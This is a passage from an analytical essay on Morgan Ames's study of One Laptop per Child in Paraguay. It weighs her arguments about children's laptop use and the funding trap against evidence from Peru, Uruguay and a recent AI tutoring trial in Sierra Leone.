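OLPC's leaders had said that the most important learning would happen outside class, where children would explore the laptop for themselves and soon overtake the adults around them. Disappointing lessons would therefore not have contradicted their theory, and what children did with the laptops in their free time was a fairer test of it.

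Ames found that about two-thirds of pupils hardly used their laptops. This group included the 15 percent whose machines no longer worked. The rest of this group, about half of all pupils, had a usable laptop but found it dull or too frustrating. Many preferred to play with friends or spend time with their families. Most of the children she met in Uruguay and Peru were no more interested.

The remaining third went online, played games, watched videos and listened to music. The XO was bad at most of this, partly because its designers had wanted to discourage it, so the children had to work around its limits. They taught one another what they discovered, and new songs and videos spread through a school from laptop to laptop. Ames admired their ingenuity. Their teaching supports one of OLPC's beliefs, that children can teach each other to use a computer without an adult, though they seldom taught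 each other programming.

In *The Media Machine*, Ames reports that children described playing with the laptop as "learning". They were partly right, since a child who works out how to get a video running on a weak computer has solved a real problem. But some may also have been repeating what adults had told them the laptop was for.

Ames judged this play by the standards of connected learning, an approach that starts from children's own interests, including games and pop culture. It makes room for children who want to watch videos, whom constructionism barely addresses, but it also requires someone to help a child get from a favourite game to reading, arithmetic or critical thinking. A handful of parents and teachers in Caacupé had ideas about how to do that. Most children had no such help, so their skill with the laptop rarely led to better literacy or numeracy.

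Companies were quicker to take an interest in what children liked. Ames told Young that Nestlé hired a Uruguayan firm to make small branded games for the XO, Nickelodeon ran a competition full of advertising, and local businesses sponsored XO events. The branded material was popular. Advertising to children was not new, since most Paraguayans already had a television, but Ames objects that these companies reached children through a machine that most adults considered educational.

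### The few success stories

OLPC's leaders also argued, more modestly, that even if the laptop inspired only a few children, those children might go on to change their towns or even their countries. Ames looked for such children and found a handful. Some made projects in Scratch or in eToys, another programming environment on the XO. Others posted photographs online or picked up basic technical skills. By 2013 several belonged to a Saturday programming club that Paraguay Educa ran.

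Ames found that each of these children had an adult, usually a mother or an aunt, who encouraged them to do more with the laptop than play games and watch videos. Many also had another computer at home, at a time when fewer than 10 percent of Paraguayans had one. OLPC's account presents such children as naturally curious and set free by the laptop. Both these children and the technically precocious boy OLPC imagined had help that its story of the self-taught child leaves out.

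There are too few cases to tell how much the encouragement mattered compared with the second computer or the child's own temperament. A keen child may also prompt a parent to encourage them. But if the laptop had been enough by itself, at least some children without such support should have succeeded, and Ames did not find any who did.

Even these children soon met obstacles. Nearly all programming languages use English words, and much of the web they wanted to explore was in English. Those who learned to program had few opportunities to use the skill in a provincial town. Gender and social class also limited what they could do. Ames told Jenkins that the project had enriched their lives but not transformed them.

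Ames describes their situation as "cruel optimism", the American cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that a person hopes will bring a better life but that stands in the way of one. It differs from ordinary disappointment because the hope itself causes some of the harm. In Ames's account, the laptop encouraged these young people to believe that talent and effort would give them access to a wider world, but the project did nothing about the barriers of language, money and jobs that kept them out. OLPC's focus on the individual also made it easy to blame a child who did not succeed.

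Berlant's phrase "cruel optimism" may be too strong for what Ames found. A teenager who enjoyed a programming club and did not become a programmer has lost little, and may have gained something. Three years is also too short to know what became of these teenagers as adults. The idea applies better to the adults who kept putting hope into a machine that could not do what they wanted, along with scarce money that could have gone to other things, including toilets.

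### A visit from OLPC

Bender visited the project in 2010, and Paraguay Educa and the schools prepared a display of success for him. Ames treats the visit as a performance in which everyone, including Bender, had a part. Derndorfer mentions that Bender led a workshop in Paraguay that June on Turtle Art, a program similar to Logo, and that the education team came away keen to use Turtle Art more.

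Ames does not accuse anyone of fraud. Schools tidy up for inspectors, and an organisation hoping to expand its project nationwide had good reason to show its best work. She calls such performances acts of devotion. For a day, people who had struggled with dead batteries and cracked screens could see the project they had hoped for and remember why they had joined it, which may have helped them to continue.

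Ames worries that people who start to believe the performance will focus on a future that may never arrive and neglect the messier present, or conclude that the change has already happened and nothing more needs to be done. Visitors can draw the same conclusion. Derndorfer arrived only weeks after Bender's workshop and left convinced that Paraguay Educa was in a very good position to run and expand the project for years. He also reported the broken laptops and complained that no evaluation results were available. But much of what he praised was what the organisation put in, such as training hours, antennas and repair visits, and he had less chance to see what pupils did with the laptops on an ordinary day.

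### One project and one observer

Ames had a better chance, but her evidence is also limited because she studied one project in depth and did most of the observing herself. Caacupé was also unusual, because earlier educational programmes had accustomed its schools to trying new things. Derndorfer's report supports her findings on breakage, but the division of pupils into those who ignored the laptop and those who played on it comes from Ames alone. He mentions plans to collect data on which programs children opened, which would have been a valuable check.

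Her fieldwork also had no comparison group, which matters most for her claims about what the laptops achieved. She told Young that children, parents and teachers felt honoured to take part, and that the XO gave many pupils their first direct experience of a computer, though she thought this might have happened within a few years anyway. That is plausible, but she could not establish it by observing only children who had laptops.

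Outside her fieldwork, Ames worked with Maria de la Paz Peña and Oscar Serafini of Paraguay Educa to compare exam scores for third- and sixth-grade pupils in the nine laptop schools with scores from nearby schools. The exams also served as a baseline for a November 2013 follow-up test of the pupils who received laptops in 2011. By 2013, though, most of the project's laptops no longer worked. If scores failed to rise, no one could tell from the exams whether the XO was a poor way to learn mathematics or was sitting at home with a broken screen. Ames could explain such a result because she had watched the screens break and the teachers go back to the blackboard.

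## What the book concludes about technology-led reform, and how other evidence bears on it

Paraguay Educa had people who could repair its laptops but ran short of money for repairs. In her 2021 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Ames writes that the organization could not persuade the donors who had eagerly paid for new laptops to keep paying for maintenance and training. *The Charisma Machine* ends by arguing that reformers in general face this problem, because the promises that win them money also set them up to fail.

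### The funding trap

Ames calls the problem a catch-22. Her 2015 paper sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Donors and governments pay for projects that promise quick and dramatic change, so reformers promise it.
2. Schools change slowly, through years of work on wiring, repairs, training and habits.
3. Reformers therefore miss their targets, and must either admit it or pretend otherwise.
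4. Funders declare the project finished in either case and stop paying.
5. The technology disappears before teachers have had time to make it an ordinary part of their work.

A project can lose donors by appearing to succeed as well as by failing. A donor who hears that laptops have already transformed a town has no obvious reason to keep paying for repairs, so a display like the one for Bender could encourage everyone involved and still shorten the project's life.

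The argument takes its history from David Tyack and Larry Cuban's *Tinkering toward Utopia* (1995), which covers a century of American school reform. Innovators, often from outside the public schools, promised in turn that film, radio, television and computers would transform teaching. The equipment proved expensive and awkward in class, and people often blamed the teachers. Research then showed that the new methods were "generally no more effective than traditional instruction and sometimes less". By then they had taken money and attention from harder reforms. McCray adds that online courses and coding boot camps peaked after the 2008 financial crisis, when public schools were losing funding and parents worried about their children's prospects.

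Cuban later studied an American school that gave its pupils laptops. The program began with federal and state grants, Silicon Valley donors and enthusiastic leaders. According to Bauerlein (2022), who reviewed the study, maintenance costs then rose every year while funding came and went. Even the teachers who used the laptops mostly taught as they had before. Cuban told the school that any connection between laptop use and achievement was indirect at best. The study fits Ames's argument about money well, but it covers only one school, and Cuban helped to write the history she relies on.

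Ames's 2021 essay applies the book's argument to a project still under way in Oakland, California. In May 2020 Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, gave $10 million to buy 25,000 Chromebooks for the city's schoolchildren. A city campaign set out to raise $12.5 million to close Oakland's digital divide "for good". By July 2021 it had handed out 29,000 laptops and 10,000 wireless hot spots. The campaign also wanted $4 million a year for maintenance and support, but a school district official said it was still raising money for the long term. Ames expected this to be the hardest part. She compares Oakland with Los Angeles, where the school district gave out 43,261 iPads in 2013 with little long-term support and the devices soon fell into disuse.

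Oakland is a useful case because Ames wrote about it before she knew how it would end, whereas most of her other examples are projects that had already faded. Researchers would have to follow many school projects from their first grant and count how many kept their funding to learn how common the trap is.

### Tinkering as the alternative

Ames thinks reformers should promise less. She told Jenkins that she would like projects to work out honestly what even a small change requires, let local people lead, and support gradual improvement over the long term. Tyack and Cuban call this approach "tinkering", in which schools keep what is valuable, rework what is not, and adapt each change to local conditions. In *David Kirp Schools Can Improve Without Disruption*, Ravitch (2022) recommends Kirp's account of three American school districts as an example of steady work succeeding. But Kirp wrote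 about districts that had succeeded, so his book is poor evidence of how often steady work fails.

Tinkering, Ames's alternative, is also hard to fund, because it needs funders who will wait for results, and by her own argument they are hard to find. She admits that even realistic reforms can struggle to win public support unless somebody presents them as rapid change.

Guzdial draws a less demanding lesson from the book, that designers need humility. He thinks OLPC might have removed unused or unusable features earlier if users had been able to report back to the designers. (*Communications of the ACM* reprinted his post in May 2020 as half of *Teaching CS humbly, and watching the AI revolution*.) A short pilot would probably have exposed the problems with the mesh network and the fragile screens. It would not have revealed the shortage of repair money, which appeared only after the first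 funding ran low.

Papert had read Tyack and Cuban ten years before OLPC began. He agreed with much of what they wrote, though he thought they had described things that accompany School's stability without finding its cause. In *Why School Reform is Impossible*, Papert (1995) wrote that reformers set out to change School, "but in the end School changes the reform". In a passage reproduced on the website The Daily Papert (2012), he compared the person who wants change to a plant or animal breeder, who can only influence processes that "have their own dynamic". The patience this implies is hard to reconcile with OLPC's plan to ship 100 million laptops in under three years.

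### Ten years of laptops in Peru

Patient funding for laptops is worth having only if the laptops help children learn. Ames could not establish whether they did in Paraguay, because her fieldwork had no comparison group. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) had one in Peru, and used ten years of records from 531 rural primary schools in poor districts. A random draw had put 296 schools in the national OLPC programme and left 235 out, so any early difference between the two groups should have been due to chance. Their exam results in 2007 and 2008 were similar.

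By the end of 2009 the laptop schools had almost one XO per pupil. Over the next seven years, their second-grade pupils did no better in national mathematics and reading exams than pupils in the other schools. *One Laptop Per Child*, the researchers' April 2025 summary for the website VoxDev, reports that the data rule out gains above 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading.

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils are within one standard deviation of the average. A gain of 0.05 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about two classmates. This study was large enough to rule out all but a tiny average gain, unlike studies that find "no significant effect" only because they are too small to detect one.

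Second graders had used the laptops for two years at most, so the researchers also followed pupils as they grew older. They found no significant effect on achievement in secondary school, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on enrolling at university.

The laptop schools did worse on one outcome. Each year, the share of primary pupils who moved up to the next grade was 1 percentage point lower than in the other schools, where it was about 87 percent. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence against a gain in scores. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold when tested alone, but only just meets a looser threshold after the researchers adjust for having tested several outcomes.

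In *Laptops in the Long-Run*, an earlier working paper version of the study, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024) reported that pupils in laptop schools were less likely to finish primary and secondary school on time. The published article reports no significant effects on completion. In a later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) put the fall in on-time primary completion at 2.1 percentage points but add that the true effect could be zero. The safest reading is that the laptops did not help and may have held a few children back.

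Children learned to use the XO. A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools found that their skills with it were 0.4 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 up about 15 places. But their skills with ordinary desktop computers improved only a little, and their internet skills did not improve. Tests of reasoning, vocabulary and working memory also showed no overall gain.

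The gap in laptop access between the two groups of schools narrowed over time. From 2011 the government gave XOs to some of the control schools, which had 0.4 laptops per pupil by 2019. In the laptop schools, the number per pupil began to fall in 2014 as machines broke or disappeared. Both changes would make a benefit harder to detect, but Cueto and colleagues found the same results when they looked only at earlier years and older pupils, for whom the gap was wider.

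The trial is a weaker test of OLPC's hope that children would explore the laptop at home, because only about a fifth of pupils took one home and hardly any schools had internet access. A separate study in Lima, cited in the working paper, found that giving primary pupils laptops with internet for home use had no short-term effect on achievement. It therefore seems unlikely that the trial missed a large benefit from home use, though the Lima result covers only the short term.

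The trial also did not compare the XO with a better laptop or examine why Peruvian officials had bought it. It does not test Ames's claims about nostalgic design or charisma, because a plainer laptop that inspired no enthusiasm might have done just as little for exam scores. Papert would also have objected to judging the laptops by exams. The school records partly address that objection, since they would have shown whether children stayed in education longer. They reveal less about what happened after school, because only 6 percent of these pupils went on to university or other tertiary education.

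### Whether teachers had enough help

Cueto and colleagues suggest that teachers needed more support. The government planned a 40-hour course for them, but more than a third of teachers in the laptop schools said in the 2013 survey that they had received no training with the XO. Teachers in these schools had no better digital skills than teachers elsewhere. They used computers in class for about 4.5 hours a week, compared with 3.7 in the control schools, a difference that could be due to chance.

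This explanation is a possible alternative to Ames's. If teachers lacked only training, the XO may have been good enough and the idea behind it sound. The Peruvian trial didn't test this, because it had no group of schools with both laptops and strong teaching support. Paraguay Educa's schools came closest to having both. Teachers there had 150 hours of training and regular help in the classroom, and most still gave up on the laptops. That is a good reason to doubt that a longer course would have made the programme in Peru succeed, though the Paraguayan teachers also gave up because of broken machines and flat batteries.

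The two explanations also overlap. OLPC's leaders planned for little teaching support because they expected children to teach themselves, and Ames told CITRIS that the support in Paraguay did make a difference while the money lasted. Roschelle read Ames's book alongside Justin Reich's *Failure to Disrupt*, which covers online courses and other learning technologies of the following decade. He is more specific about what good support involves. He thinks technology has to solve a problem that teachers themselves experience, and teachers have to take ownership of it. The XO's 200 e-books may have come closest to solving such a problem in rural Peru, where only a fifth of the schools had a library.

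Another Peruvian study suggests that schools may also need time to benefit from new technology. Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023), whose results the working paper summarises, tracked primary schools before and after they gained internet access. Second-grade scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five. This supports Ames's view that a technology can become useful once it is ordinary. However, the study was not a randomised trial, and the laptop schools had just as long to adjust but showed no such improvement.

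### Governments that kept paying

More support for teachers adds to a programme's yearly costs. Uruguay has met these costs through steady government funding for its national laptop programme, Plan Ceibal. In 2021 Ames called it the only OLPC project still running, although it had trouble with upkeep and with repairs in remote areas.

Uruguay is a counterexample to the claim that funders leave regardless of whether a project succeeds. It suggests that the trap mainly affects projects that depend on donors, who can move on to something newer. A programme with a secure place in a national budget can survive long after the excitement fades. Ames treats Uruguay as an exception, but it was one of OLPC's two largest customers, with about a third of all the laptops, so a general argument about technology-led reform has to account for it.

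Peru's government also stayed involved. It kept giving XOs to more schools while the number in the first schools declined, and it distributed about a million tablets during the pandemic. Its record supports Ames's point that new devices attract money more easily than old ones, but not her point that funders withdraw.

Steady funding does not seem to have helped Uruguayan children go further in school. Yanguas (2020) compared age groups that had more or less exposure to the laptops in childhood. Cueto and colleagues report that she found no effect on enrolling in or finishing high school, or on entering higher education. She also found some evidence that university students had shifted from science and technology to the social sciences, the opposite of what OLPC's programmers would have wanted. Yanguas did not measure what pupils learned in class, and comparing age groups gives weaker evidence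 than assigning laptops at random. In a second paper, on Argentina, she found that better access to computers and the internet improved promotion and graduation in secondary schools.

The Uruguayan results raise doubts about Ames's alternative as well as about OLPC. Plan Ceibal had national leadership and long-term funding, much as she recommends, but by this measure it achieved little. Patience may be necessary, but the purpose of the laptops also matters.

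### Programmes that did raise scores

Computers have raised test scores elsewhere in the developing world when schools used them for particular learning platforms. The working paper lists 13 such studies, including the trial of technology-aided instruction in India by Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019). Results were generally better than for laptops alone, especially when pupils used the software after school as extra lessons.

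These studies limit Ames's conclusion. A new technology can improve learning fairly quickly if it comes with a set task, guidance and time. But the extra lessons might have raised scores without any computer, and there is much less evidence about using such software in the normal school day. Constructionists would also object that guided practice is close to the kind of teaching Papert wanted computers to replace, and that it is more likely to raise exam scores than spending a month making a game.

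An AI tutor has since raised scores in a programme of this kind. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced the results of Google DeepMind's eight-week trial with 1,763 pupils. The researchers asked teachers to use the Gemini tutor in half of their weekly mathematics lessons. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, according to the technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026). Pupils were meant to spend 12 hours with the tutor and spent 15 on average, according to Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*. The tutor had a set place in lessons, which the XO seldom had in Peru or Paraguay. The trial was too short to test Ames's argument about funding.
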